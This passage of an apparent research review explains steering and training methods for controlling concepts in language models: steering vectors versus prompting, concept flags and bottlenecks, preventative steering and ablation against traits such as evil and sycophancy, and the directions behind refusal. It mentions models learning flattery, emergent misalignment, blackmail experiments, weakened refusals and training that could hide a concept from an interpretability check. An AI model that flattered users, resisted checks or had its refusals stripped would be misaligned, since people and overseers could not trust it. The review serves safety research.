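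The experimenters then found that clamping the feature to a fixed value worked better than adding to it. Sampling less randomly and penalizing repeated words made the text more fluent. Steering eight Eiffel Tower features across four layers helped only slightly, perhaps because the features were redundant. The system prompt still worked better than steering after each of these changes.

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) improved steering with sparse autoencoders by changing how they chose and labelled the features. They used posts from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites where users tag posts with topics such as "baseball", and looked for features that are active on posts with a given tag but not on others. They kept the best 50 matches per forum after filtering and tuned the clamping strength for each match. On Gemma-2-9B, the features from several forums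 scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench. Prompting still scored higher, and its scores also rose with the new labels, probably because labels such as "baseball" are easier to understand than many of the automatic ones.

But AxBench tests whether a method can steer towards a concept that someone else has chosen, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen tested whether the best-matched features steer towards the concepts they match. A developer who needs a particular concept may find that no feature fits it. Better feature selection still helps a lot when the list of concepts is fixed. Bao and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Arad and colleagues in which it raised the score of sparse autoencoder features on Gemma-2-9B from 0.191 to 0.546, about half of prompting's score.

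### The Science paper

Daniel Beaglehole's group was much more optimistic about steering. Their first preprint, *Aggregate and conquer* (Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues, 2025), demonstrated it mostly through examples. They used the Recursive Feature Machine to find a direction at every layer, added all the directions at once and set the strength separately for each concept and model. As few as 64 labelled prompts were enough to find a concept's directions. They steered Llama and Gemma models towards other human languages, programming languages and Shakespearean English, and combined concepts by adding their vectors, for example to get dishonest answers in verse. Earlier contrastive methods failed on some of these concepts.

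The later version, by Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025), became the *Science* paper of February 2026. The researchers tested 512 concepts in five classes and found that newer and larger models were more steerable, that vectors transferred between human languages, and that steering could improve a model's capabilities more than standard prompting did. Radhakrishnan told MIT News that the method can activate concepts in ways that prompting can't.

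The finding about size is compatible with AxBench. Bao and colleagues' best vectors also scored higher on each larger model. Prompting improves with size as well, so the gap between the two methods is what matters for a developer. That gap shows no consistent trend in their table. Steering beat prompting at 2 billion parameters, lost at 9 billion, and won narrowly at 32 billion.

The claim about capabilities is harder to compare with AxBench, because getting a model to do a task better is a different test from getting it to mention a concept. The claim also depends on the prompt used for comparison. "Standard prompting" is a weaker baseline than the best prompt anyone could find, and a researcher who tunes the vector's strength should also tune the prompt's wording. AxBench tuned the steering but not the prompts, and prompting still did better. The capability result is therefore good evidence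 that steering can add something to an ordinary instruction, but weaker evidence that no instruction could match it.

A follow-up from the same group compares steering with fine-tuning. Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, let the strength depend on the activation. At each layer they train a "sensing vector" c, and the strength for a token is the dot product of c with the activation, plus a constant:

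h′ = h + (c · h + b)u

If c is zero, this is ordinary addition with strength b. If c is −u, the result is h + (b − h · u)u, which is clamping to the value b. Training can produce either of these or something else.

Hsu and colleagues tested 11 tasks, such as translating, reasoning step by step and writing code in C++, on three Llama models and one Qwen model. With ten example answers per task, plus up to 200 labelled prompts for finding the direction, their new steering method beat fixed-strength steering in nearly every case and matched or exceeded LoRA and a relative of LoReFT. The labelled prompts gave the steering methods information that the fine-tuning methods didn't get, though labels take much less work to produce than full answers. The prompts never mentioned the target behaviour, so the tests don't show whether an instruction such as "answer in C++" would have worked just as well.

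On several tasks, a random direction also steered the model when the steering strength could vary with the activation, although it generally did worse than a real concept direction. Some of concept vectors' success therefore comes from the trained strength rather than the concept.

### Why the studies disagree

The choice of concepts probably matters most. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their automatic labels lean towards particular words and miss abstract ideas. Using a certain word is about the easiest thing to ask for in a prompt. *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (2026) shows how much scores can vary with the target alone. It applies AxBench's scoring to the six levels of Bloom's taxonomy, which teachers use to rank tasks from simple recall to evaluation. The same method scored 1.399 on "evaluate" and below 0.51 on "remember", which requires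 the model not to elaborate as it usually does. That difference is larger than the gap between prompting and sparse autoencoder features in AxBench.

How the researchers handled steering strength matters nearly as much, as shown by the jump from 0.072 to 0.663 for the same kind of vector. Jørgensen and Hansen partly blame AxBench's tuning, which they say used one strength for all features, but Wu and colleagues write that they chose a strength for each concept. If so, tuning per concept can't explain why the newer features did better, and the likelier causes are the selection of features, clamping and a different range of strengths.

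The judges differ as well. Jørgensen and Hansen found that GPT-4o-mini had given a concept grade of 0 to some answers that matched the target topic or came very close. Because the grades are combined with a harmonic mean, one such mistake reduces an answer's overall score to 0. They also had a small group of Danish students grade answers. The students were somewhat more generous than the model, but Jørgensen and Hansen found no clear sign that the model favoured one method over another. If the model is equally harsh on every method, its harshness lowers the scores without changing the ranking.

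Scores also depend on how much bad writing the evaluation tolerates. Hsu and colleagues score only whether the answer does the task. AxBench scores fluency too, but a method can still give up some fluency to express more of the concept. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces* rescored AxBench with a minimum grade for fluency and instruction-following. The steering methods ranked in the same order at every minimum the benchmark could support. When the minimum was above 1.2, scores fell sharply, most of all for the methods that steered hardest, and at 1.7 there was no concept on which every method passed.

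A fluent, relevant answer can still be wrong, and AxBench's grades don't measure correctness. Steering every token cut Qwen's accuracy on the maths problems from 97% to about 7%, while a prompt cut it only to 93%.

### When steering is worth using anyway

A developer who only wants a model to mention a topic should write a prompt. Steering makes more sense when an instruction is too imprecise, too easy to override or irrelevant to the goal.

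Steering strength is a number, so a developer can ask for slightly more or much more of a concept without finding words for the difference. AxBench doesn't measure this advantage, because its scores reflect only the best strength for each concept. In its tests, every increase in strength lowered the instruction grades, and at the earlier layers the concept grades rose and then fell. Adjusting the strength therefore works only over a limited range, which a developer has to find for each concept.

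Users can also counteract a prompt with their own instructions. Bao and colleagues tested this by rewriting the test instructions to tell the model to avoid the target concept. Prompting was the least robust method. Applying vectors to every token was the most robust, but it also did the most damage to mathematical ability. Steering four tokens was more robust than prompting and less harmful than steering every token.

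Steering with a strength that varies with the activation can push different parts of one answer in different directions, while a fixed strength can only push the whole answer one way. Hsu and colleagues asked a Llama model to copy a text and write two versions of it in a fixed data format. Using a single steering vector at each layer, their method made one version more positive and the other more negative while leaving the format and the copied text intact. This is an improvement over fixed-strength steering but not necessarily over prompting, since a prompt could ask for the same thing.

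The same concept vector can both change a behaviour and track it. Hsu and colleagues found that the directions learned by LoRA and the other fine-tuning method were barely better than random ones at detecting the concept, so tracking the behaviour after fine-tuning would require a separate detector.

A worse score may not matter to researchers. Jørgensen and Hansen call steering a form of controlled damage and doubt its value in products, but they still use it to check whether a feature's label is right. A prompt can't test that because it doesn't act on the feature directly. Experiments like Anthropic's on desperation and blackmail also need steering, because telling the model to feel desperate would also reveal what the experimenter was looking for.

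## Can training make a chosen concept easier to find and control?

Steering uses the directions a network has already learned, but a developer who controls the training can try to choose how the network represents a concept. One way is to add a term to the training loss that pulls the concept towards a chosen direction. Another is to make the network base its predictions on a list of named concepts. Developers can also apply an existing concept vector during fine-tuning, usually to stop the network from learning an unwanted trait.

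### Sparse Concept Anchoring

Fraser and Wielopolski tested anchoring on small networks that reproduce colours. An encoder turns a colour's red, green and blue values into an activation of four or five numbers. The network scales the activation to length 1, and a decoder turns it back into a colour. The anchored concept was "red", and its chosen direction was the first coordinate, (1, 0, 0, 0). The training loss is a sum:

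total loss = reconstruction error + separation term + concept terms

The reconstruction error is the squared difference between the original colour and the reproduced one. The separation term keeps activations from bunching together. It raises the cosine between every two activations in a batch to the power of 100 and averages the results. A pair with a cosine of 0.99 contributes 0.37, but one with a cosine of 0.9 contributes only 0.00003. The term therefore affects only activations that point in almost the same or almost opposite directions.

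The concept terms pull activations towards a chosen place or push them away from it. Here z is the activation after scaling and v is the chosen direction:

| Term | Formula | Effect | Applies to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor | 1 − z · v | Pulls towards a direction | Labelled examples |
| Subspace | Sum of zᵢ² outside the chosen coordinates | Pulls into a set of coordinates | Labelled examples |
| Reversed anchor | max(0, z · v) | Pushes away from a direction | All examples |
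| Reversed subspace | Sum of zᵢ² inside the chosen coordinates | Pushes out of a set of coordinates | All examples |

For the activation (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0), the anchor term for red is 0.4 and the reversed subspace term for the first coordinate is 0.36. Each term also has a weight. Fraser and Wielopolski found no fixed weights that worked well, so they changed them during training, on schedules they tuned by hand while watching the activations move.

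The labels were few and noisy. Pure red was labelled "red" only 8% of the times it appeared, and other colours got the label less often the further they were from red. On average, 83 of the 96,064 training samples had the label, or about 0.09%. The supervision was less sparse than this percentage suggests, because the training colours came from a grid of just 512 and each appeared about 188 times. The labelling formula implies that roughly 30 of the 512 colours, or 6%, had the label at least once. Text in a language model's training data rarely repeats like this, so labelling the same percentage of samples might achieve less in a language model.

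Fraser and Wielopolski then tried to remove red in two ways. Suppression subtracts the red component from the activation while the network runs. Deletion permanently sets the weights that write to or read from the first coordinate to zero. The table shows how much each method raised the reconstruction error, which was 0.00 for every colour beforehand.

| Colour | Suppression, attraction only | Deletion, attraction only | Suppression, with repulsion | Deletion, with repulsion |
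|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | +0.28 | +0.33 | +0.21 | +0.34 |
| Cyan | 0.00 | +0.34 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Lime, purple, black, grey, white | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

In the network with attraction terms only, suppression raised red's error from 0.000 to 0.284. Reproducing pure red as mid-grey would give an error of 0.25, and reproducing it as a random colour would give 0.33 on average. After suppression, the network therefore retained almost no information that the colour was red, but it still reproduced unrelated colours accurately.

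Deletion also ruined cyan, the opposite of red, because the network had stored cyan at the negative end of the same coordinate and deletion removes both ends. Suppression does not affect cyan because it acts only on activations that point towards red.

To fix this, Fraser and Wielopolski added two repulsion terms. One pushes all colours out of the first coordinate, and the other pushes them away from the direction opposite to red. The repulsion was strong early in training to clear the coordinate, and then the anchor term pulled red into it. Deletion now raised red's error to 0.343 and left cyan unharmed. But this network also had five numbers in its activation instead of four, and two hidden layers of 10 units instead of one layer of 16, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from repulsion.

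Each published network was also the most selective of 60 training runs, a choice that a developer who trains one large model can't make. Selectivity here is the R² for predicting the damage to a colour from its similarity to red. For suppression, the average was 0.95, with a standard deviation of 0.02, and the chosen network scored 0.99, so a typical run was nearly as good. For deletion, the average was 0.86, with a standard deviation of 0.15, and the chosen network scored 0.98.

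The deletion result does show that the decoder had no second copy of red to fall back on. An activation of five numbers leaves little room for another copy, whereas a language model has thousands of numbers at every layer. Fraser and Wielopolski did not test their method on language. They acknowledge that labels for text are more subjective than labels for colours, that similarity between ideas depends on context, and that nobody knows which layers of a transformer to constrain. They also warn that after deletion, the encoder may produce unusually short activations, before scaling, for colours it can no longer represent, which could reveal what the developer removed.

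### Concept flags in a language model

In *Efficient Representations are Controllable Representations*, Ye and Cui (2026) fixed the location of five concepts in Phi-3-Mini, a language model with 3.8 billion parameters. They reserved 16 of the 3,072 numbers in its residual stream as flags for dogs, cats, animals, food and programming, giving each concept one to four neighbouring numbers. A flag should be high when the model's text draws on the concept and zero otherwise.

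The training data were about 50,000 texts, or 100 million tokens, written by other language models. Each text was labeled with a random subset of the five concepts. A concept label applies if writing the text requires knowledge of the concept, so a text can be labeled as about dogs without containing the word "dog".

Training had two stages. In the first, Ye and Cui wrote the correct flag values into the activations at every layer, so the model could learn to use them without having to produce them. In the second, they stopped supplying the values and added a loss term for the model's own flags:

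position loss = average of (actual flag value − correct flag value)²

The weight of this term increased over the second stage. After that stage, the flags were reliable from layer 5 on. They also switched on while the model read the user's text, although the loss covered only the model's own replies.

Ye and Cui then forced the flags to chosen values and compared the outputs. When they asked for a funny story and forced "animals" and "dogs" on, the model wrote about a mischievous dog called Rover. With "animals" on and "dogs" off, it wrote about an owl and a squirrel. With "programming", "animals" and "dogs" all on, it wrote about a dog learning to code. Forcing the flags could also override the question. When asked for its favourite animal with "animals" off and "food" on, the model wrote that it was more interested in cooking.

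### Does the model depend on the flags?

Ye and Cui conclude that the model came to rely on the flags. They had expected it to write the flags only to satisfy the loss and to keep using its own copies of the concepts elsewhere. They argue that the model gradually dropped those copies because keeping a second copy of a concept wastes space.

The forced outputs are weaker evidence for this than they seem. Ye and Cui write that nothing in the training procedure requires the model to use the flags, but the first stage strongly encourages this use. Since a label describes a whole text, a flag can indicate at the start of a reply what the rest will be about, which the prompt may not reveal. Using this information improves the model's predictions. Forcing the flags later recreates the same situation, so the model uses them as it learned to. The outputs therefore show use in the sense defined earlier,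 but they don't show that the model relies on its own flags when nobody interferes. Ye and Cui also give only examples, with no success rate over many prompts.

A better test would replace a flag with an uninformative value, such as its average over many texts, and check whether the model could still write competently about dogs. Setting the flag to zero is a different test, because the model has learned that zero means "not about dogs".

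Linear probes provide more direct evidence. Ye and Cui trained them at layer 10 to detect each concept, first in the original model and then in the trained model without its 16 flag numbers.

| Concept | Original model, all 3,072 numbers | Trained model, flags left out |
|---|---|---|
| Dogs | 70.2% | 59.9% |
| Cats | 77.8% | 59.7% |
| Animals | 82.0% | 72.2% |
| Food | 84.0% | 74.6% |
| Programming | 97.5% | 93.2% |
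| Average | 82.3% | 71.9% |
| Finance (no flag) | 87.0% | 85.4% |

The average fell by 10.4 points, compared with 1.6 points for finance, the control concept, so the concepts with flags became harder to read from the rest of the activation. But much of the information stayed, especially for programming, where a probe without the flags was still right 93% of the time. Ye and Cui also say that some of it persists. They probed only one of the 32 layers, and a linear probe can miss information that the model stores in other ways.

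Ye and Cui also didn't compare the model with one trained on the same texts without flags. Fine-tuning on 50,000 texts about dogs, cats, food and programming could change how a model represents those topics even without flags. Finance was not one of the five concepts, so the results for finance can't rule this out.

The explanation depends on space in the activation being scarce, but the perplexity measurements suggest that it isn't very scarce. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 11.04 to 11.16 (about 1%) with 16 flag numbers, to 12.04 with 64, and to 12.22 with 128. If losing 16 numbers raises perplexity so little, training gives the model only a weak incentive to remove its old copies. The results are consistent with partial dependence but don't establish it.

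### Concept bottlenecks

A network with anchors or flags can still represent a concept somewhere else. A concept bottleneck is meant to prevent this by making the output depend on a layer of named concepts. In the original design, from 2020, the network first predicts a value for each concept and then predicts the answer from those values alone. If the second step is linear, each concept's contribution is easy to calculate. For example, if the zebra score is 2 × stripes + 1 × hooves, an image with stripes at 0.9 and hooves at 0.8 scores 2.6. Setting stripes to zero lowers the score to 0.8.

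This requires a label for every concept, and no list of named concepts covers everything a text or picture contains. Later versions for generating text and images therefore add a channel for unnamed information, plus a loss term that keeps this channel perpendicular to the named concepts. The loss only partly separates the two, because a perpendicular direction can still carry information correlated with a named concept. Fraser and Wielopolski also cite evidence that the concepts in a bottleneck may not correspond to meaningful features of the input.

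The largest example is Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters that the company Guide Labs built and described in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026). The company extracted tags from millions of documents, merged them into more than 33,000 concepts and trained a second model that labelled over a trillion tokens. The language model's concept layer sits between the transformer and the final step that scores words. Each word's score is an exact sum of contributions, so an experimenter can amplify or suppress a concept by changing its contribution.

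The concept layer takes up 4% of the parameters. Steerling-8B's benchmark results were within about 10% of the average for open models of similar size, which had used 2 to 16 times as much computing power in training. The concept layer, the smaller amount of computing power or both could explain the gap. Madsen and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by training smaller models of many sizes with and without the layer. The layer lowered performance slightly, and the loss did not grow with scale. Larger models also predicted the concepts more accurately and passed more of their predictions through them. All these measurements are the company's own.

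The designs differ most in how many labels they need and in how easily the network can bypass the chosen location:

| | Anchoring | Trained flags | Steerling-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | About 0.09% of samples for red | Every training text | Over a trillion tokens |
| Concepts with a fixed place | Red, plus vivid colours in some runs | 5 | Over 33,000 |
| Where else a concept could go | The other 3 or 4 numbers | The other 3,056 numbers | The unnamed channel |
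| Test network | Colour autoencoder | 3.8 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |

Developers can also add a bottleneck after training. Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, studied sparse autoencoders for models that combine vision and language. Most of the features were hard to interpret, hard to steer with or both, and concepts that users wanted were often missing. They removed the weak features and added a small bottleneck for concepts that the user supplies, leaving the original network unchanged. Across those models and image generators, this improved their measures of interpretability by 32.1% and steerability by 14.5%.

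### Adding an unwanted trait during training

A model can learn unwanted traits from its fine-tuning data. A model fine-tuned on customer-service transcripts, for example, might learn a habit of flattery along with facts about the company's products. In 2025, Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues proposed a counterintuitive defence called preventative steering. They add the vector for the unwanted trait to the model's activations throughout fine-tuning, then remove it when training ends. They call vectors for character traits persona vectors, and compute each one as the difference in mean activations between responses that show the trait and responses that show its opposite.

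This might work because any vector the experimenter adds counts towards the trait component that the later layers receive. Suppose fitting the training data requires a component of 3, and the model's own component is 1. Training adjusts the weights until the total is 3.

| What the experimenter does during training | The model's own component afterwards |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 |
| Adds 2 | 1 |
| Adds 3 | 0 |
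| Subtracts 1 | 4 |
| Sets the component to zero at every step | 1 |

If the experimenter adds 2, the vector supplies the full amount needed to fit the data, so the weights don't need to change. If the experimenter adds 3, the total is too high, so training pushes the model's own component down and the model ends up with less of the trait than it started with. In the last row, the later layers receive zero regardless of the weights, so changing that component would not reduce the training loss.

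Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, tested this with an "evil" trait and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba. Another language model rated how evil the answers were from 0 to 100. After ordinary fine-tuning on strongly evil answers, Qwen scored 91.7. With the evil vector added at strength 2 during training, it scored 33.3. A random vector of the same length and a sycophancy vector barely helped, leaving 98% and 95% of the undefended score, so the defence depends on the vector's direction.

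Stronger steering defended better, with the score falling from 63.3 at strength 1 to 2.8 at strength 9. To see what else the vector blocked, Grant and colleagues trained the model on evil answers written entirely in capital letters. A selective defence would let the model learn the capitals but not the evil. The share of output in capitals was 99.4% without the vector and 50.8% at strength 2. At strength 3 or above, the vector blocked the capitals as well as the evil.

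Several measurements fit the example above. The training signal pushed the activations towards evil without the vector and away from evil with it. After training, the defended model's own activations had a smaller component along the evil vector than the original model's. When a model that had already learned to be evil was trained further on evil data, its score ended up 61 points lower with the vector than without it.

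But the model can evidently learn the trait through directions other than the evil vector. When Grant and colleagues left the activations alone and removed only the part of the training signal that lay along that vector, the model scored 89.6 after one pass through the data, against 90.0 with the signal intact. The defence also doesn't work simply by making the evil data easier to predict. At strength 2, the vector made those data slightly harder to predict, and the defence kept improving as the strength increased.

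### How well preventative steering replicates

Grant and colleagues repeated the test on six traits with the same model, and on evil with three others. The vector reduced the trait every time, but by very different amounts. The hallucination score fell only from 99.3 to 86.0. On Llama-3.1-8B, the evil score was still 55.8 with the vector, but only 0.9 with inoculation prompting, which uses a prompt asking for evil during training and removes it afterwards. On a smaller Qwen model, the vector barely changed the hallucination score (99.2 to 98.5) but cut the score for talking like a pirate from 95.2 to 2.5.

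Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, found similarly mixed results for sycophancy and hallucination. Without the vector, fine-tuning raised both traits to between 89% and 100%. With the vector at the highest strength they tried, 3, the traits remained at these levels:

| Model | Sycophancy | Hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.8% | 77.3% |
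| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.9% | 94.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 76.4% | 70.0% |

In both studies, the defence against hallucination was weak on most models. This may be because "hallucination" covers several concepts, as the detection studies suggested, and one vector supplies only one direction. In tests by Grant and colleagues, the vector for evil also defended against sycophancy, but the vector for sycophancy did little against evil, so traits overlap in ways that aren't obvious from their names.

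Tang and colleagues found little change in the models' scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, or in the coherence of their answers. Chen and Arditi had recommended preventative steering partly for this reason. But the vectors also changed how often the models complied with harmful requests. On Qwen2.5-7B, the hallucination vector cut the success rate of one set of attacks from 72.3% to 4.4%, a much larger change than it made to hallucination itself. Fine-tuning on the hallucination data had probably weakened the model's refusals, and the vector may have partly reversed that. Tang and colleagues ran each setting only once, so small differences may be noise.

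### Removing a concept during fine-tuning

Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Helena Casademunt and colleagues proposed in 2025, projects the unwanted concept out of the activations throughout training, whereas preventative steering adds it. The method usually removes several directions, and it also removes them from the training signal that flows backwards through the network. The model can't use the concept to fit the data, so the hope is that it learns the intended task another way. This corresponds to the last row of the earlier table, where the model's own component stays at 1.

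Fitting the data still requires the trait, so training may produce it through directions that the experimenter left alone. How much this matters depends on how completely the chosen directions cover the concept.

*Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compared both methods in nine set-ups across several model families. In each, the data taught a trait to keep and a trait to avoid. In one set-up, the answers were in French, which the model should learn, and gave dangerous advice about extreme sports. Training on such narrow bad advice can make a model behave badly on unrelated questions, which researchers call emergent misalignment.

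Averaged over the nine set-ups, concept ablation fine-tuning gave a worse trade-off between the two traits than preventative steering or inoculation prompting. Riché and colleagues' own method gave the best trade-offs. It trains a small set of extra weights on the unwanted trait, attaches them, frozen, while the model learns the task, and then discards them. This follows the same logic as preventative steering, with weights in place of a vector. Results differed a lot between set-ups, and Riché and colleagues say the uncertainty is too wide for firm conclusions beyond the set-ups they tested. The average also doesn't show that ablation fails in general, since ablation depends on how well the experimenter chooses the directions.

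*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) summarises a more favourable result for ablation, from a 2026 study by Drake and Eberstadt. They removed one persona direction throughout LoRA fine-tuning, which reduced broad misalignment from 4.75% to 1.6% while the model still learned its narrow coding task. Removing a random direction reduced misalignment only to 4.4%. When they fine-tuned all the weights of a 32-billion-parameter model, the same method reduced misalignment from 21.4% to 9.8%.

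Drake and Eberstadt also steered a model away from the persona direction during full fine-tuning, and misalignment rose from about 24% to about 51%. A random vector of the same length lowered it. The numerical example predicts this difference between steering and projection. Subtracting a fixed amount leaves a shortfall that the weights can make up, so once the subtraction stops, the model has more of the trait than it would have had without steering. Projection removes whatever the weights write along the direction, so writing more has no effect. The reversal comes from one training run per condition, on a 7-billion-parameter model and openly harmful medical data, so it may not hold elsewhere.

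### Intentional design

Goodfire, a company that builds interpretability tools, presents these methods as early steps in a larger programme it calls "intentional design". The aim is to use such tools to decide what a model learns from each training example. Goodfire's essay *Intentionally designing the future of AI* names preventative steering and concept ablation fine-tuning among its inspirations.

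Goodfire's example is a text in which the model solves maths problems while talking like a pirate. Ordinary training teaches both habits. Goodfire breaks the training signal down by sparse autoencoder feature to show which concepts the example would strengthen, and a developer could then keep the maths and reject the pirate speech. Goodfire says that removing the pirate directions from the training signal fails because the network learns the habit another way. An experiment by Grant and colleagues supports this, since removing the evil component from the signal had almost no effect.

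Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, put the idea into a formula. Much post-training rewards a model for preferred answers while penalising it for moving too far from its original behaviour. The best solution to that problem is:

new probability of an answer ∝ original probability × exp(reward / β)

The constant β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose β is 1, two answers start out equally likely, and one gets an extra point of reward only because it flatters the user. That answer's probability rises from 50% to about 73%. If a developer can measure flattery and subtract the extra point from the reward, the two answers stay equally likely.

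Bhalla and colleagues describe four ways to take a concept out of the training signal: subtracting the concept's score from the reward, steering towards the concept during training, prompting for it during training, or filtering out the data that teach it. To test these methods, they rewrote the training data for 5% of prompts so that Llama-3.1-8B would learn a trait such as overconfidence or excessive formality. The methods reduced the traits substantially, but the amount varied by trait, and filtering was less reliable for traits that spread across a whole answer.

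The same framework can also make a model learn more of a wanted concept. The developer steers against the concept during training, so the weights have to produce more of it to fit the data. Bhalla and colleagues used their methods to strengthen safeguards and to make a model more playful. The increase in misalignment that Drake and Eberstadt saw may be a harmful case of this effect.

Training against a readout may hide a concept from that readout instead of removing it, though Goodfire says modified methods have held up in its own tests. The essay also notes that interpretability tools become less trustworthy as an independent check on a model if developers use them to shape it. Goodfire suggests training with one set of tools and testing with another. This would help only if the two sets fail in different ways, and Goodfire acknowledges that current tools rely heavily on the same assumption,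 that concepts are linear directions.

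## Why does the same vector work on some inputs and fail on others?

A steering vector can work well on average and still push the model the wrong way on many individual inputs. Suppose an experimenter adds a vector to ten prompts and measures how far it shifts the model towards the intended answer on each one. If the shift is +2 on seven prompts and −1 on the other three, the average is +1.1, even though the vector made the intended answer less likely on those three.

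### How often steering fails or reverses

Early studies mostly reported averages. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, measured the effect on each input. They used 40 datasets, mostly about a model's personality and opinions, and two chat models, Llama-2-7B and Qwen-1.5-14B. Every item is a question with two options, one of which matches the target behaviour. The model's leaning is:

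propensity = score of the matching option − score of the other option

Tan and colleagues added each vector at seven multipliers from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line to each input's propensities. The slope of this line is the input's steerability. If the slope is negative, the vector has the opposite of its intended effect, and they call the input anti-steerable. In several datasets, almost half the inputs were anti-steerable. In some datasets, the inputs formed two clusters, with the vector pushing one in the intended direction and the other in the opposite direction.

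*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff et al., 2025) reports similar results for Llama-2-7B-Chat on 36 multiple-choice datasets. Steering moved about a third of all test inputs in the wrong direction, and the share ranged from 3% on some datasets to 50%, no better than chance, on others.

Free text is closer to how people use these models than a choice between two options. In *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) steered three small models (1.7 to 3 billion parameters) towards 150 concepts on 50 prompts at many strengths, which produced 1.4 million answers. A judge model labelled each answer as understeered (the concept is missing), successful, or oversteered (the answer no longer addresses the prompt coherently). Success rates ranged from 11% to 23%, depending on the model and the type of vector. These rates seem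 to average over all strengths, including some far too weak or too strong, so a well-chosen strength would do better. The labels also don't distinguish vectors that had no effect from vectors that had the opposite effect.

### Incidental features in the vector

One possible cause is contamination, in which the vector picks up an incidental feature of its training examples. Suppose a vector raises the model's propensity to choose the matching answer by 1 but also favours option A over option B by 1.5. The propensity then rises by 2.5 when A is the matching answer and falls by 0.5 when B is. If each option matches on half the inputs, the average effect is +1, even though the vector lowers the propensity on half of them.

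Tan and colleagues found that in many datasets, how well a vector steered the model depended heavily on whether the matching option was A or B, or "Yes" or "No". They had balanced the letters and words when building the vectors, so any preference for A should mostly have cancelled out. The later layers may therefore respond more readily to the same vector when the answer is in a certain position. The favoured position differed between datasets, and in many of them these biases left most of the variation in steering unexplained.

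Braun and colleagues tested whether the format of the training prompts causes these failures. They built vectors from seven kinds of prompts, which varied in whether they included instructions, worked examples and a pre-written answer. The vectors for one behaviour often pointed in different directions, with cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86, but they worked about equally well and tended to succeed and fail on the same datasets. This suggests that prompt format did not cause most of the failures. An incidental feature of the questions could still be responsible, because all seven formats used the same questions.

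A contaminated vector should also fail when the surrounding prompt changes. Tan and colleagues changed the system or user prompt by adding text that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. Datasets that were easy to steer with the original prompts mostly remained so, with a rank correlation of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. Vectors transferred somewhat less well between prompts when the unsteered model behaved differently on them. This matters because developers usually want to steer a model towards behaviour it doesn't already show.

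Steerability was also similar in the two models, with a correlation of 0.77 across datasets. Since the models were trained differently, the failures they share seem to come from the behaviour or the questions about it.

### Behaviours without a single direction

A behaviour may not have a single direction. Suppose that for three inputs, the activation differences between matching and non-matching answers are (4, 0), (4, 0) and (−2, 3). Their average, (2, 1), is the steering vector. Its dot product is 8 with each of the first two differences and −1 with the third. If each input responds along its own difference, the vector strengthens the behaviour on the first two inputs and slightly weakens it on the third.

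Braun and colleagues found that when the individual differences pointed in similar directions, the vector had larger effects overall and had the opposite effect on fewer inputs. Steering was also more reliable when the two sets of activations were better separated along the vector's direction. They measured this separation with the discriminability index, which is the gap between the two averages divided by the typical spread around them. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a master's thesis on the same datasets, Braun (2026) concludes that a constant shift is often too simple to match how the model represents a behaviour.

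Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, appear to contradict this. Across 50 behaviours on Llama-3.1-8B, the difference between positive and negative examples had almost no correlation with steering performance (−0.045). But they describe a raw difference, while the discriminability index divides the difference by the spread. A difference of 4 with a spread of 4 gives an index of 1, while a difference of 1 with a spread of 0.25 gives an index of 4, so a behaviour with a larger difference can be less well separated. Bas and Novak also scored how strongly free text showed a trait, not how many inputs moved in the right direction. Both results may therefore be correct, although nobody has yet shown that the index predicts success in free text.

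The types of behaviour that failed in their study also suggest that a single direction can be insufficient. For personality traits, steered answers scored 90.8 out of 100, compared with 87.9 when the same model was prompted for the trait. For public figures such as Marie Curie, steering scored 51.4 and prompting scored 89.1. To imitate Curie, a model needs her biography, her field and her manner of speaking, and adding a single direction is unlikely to supply all of them.

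Models may represent some concepts along a curve. If a model arranges the days of the week in a circle, the direction that leads one day forward changes around the circle and reverses at opposite points, so a fixed vector would move some days forward and others back. Linear methods can miss much of what a model stores this way. When Billa asked Gemma-2-2B which country a capital belongs to, a small nonlinear network recovered every answer from the activations, while the logit lens recovered 28% at its best layer.

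*The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering (2026)* argues that once a model has more concepts than dimensions, some concept directions must overlap, so steering one concept will interfere with others even if the vector is perfect. But this interference could be small, because thousands of directions can be nearly perpendicular. Overlap alone therefore doesn't explain why a third of inputs move the wrong way.

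### Refusal: one direction or many?

If one direction controls a behaviour, adding it should induce the behaviour where it doesn't normally occur, and removing it should suppress the behaviour where it does. Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) ran both tests on refusals in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*. They define steering dimensionality as the smallest number of directions that gives reliable control in both tests. Control should improve as they add directions up to that number, then level off. An answer counted as a success only if it was also coherent, so gibberish in place of a refusal didn't pass.

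Wang and colleagues compared two kinds of refusal. In the first, the model declines a harmful request because of its safety training. In the second, which they call refusal in general contexts, the model has been instructed to refuse everything, so it declines even a request to compare nuclear fission with fusion. The two kinds of refusal can be worded almost identically. For each kind, Wang and colleagues used three methods to extract sets of one, two, three and five directions, which they tested on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B.

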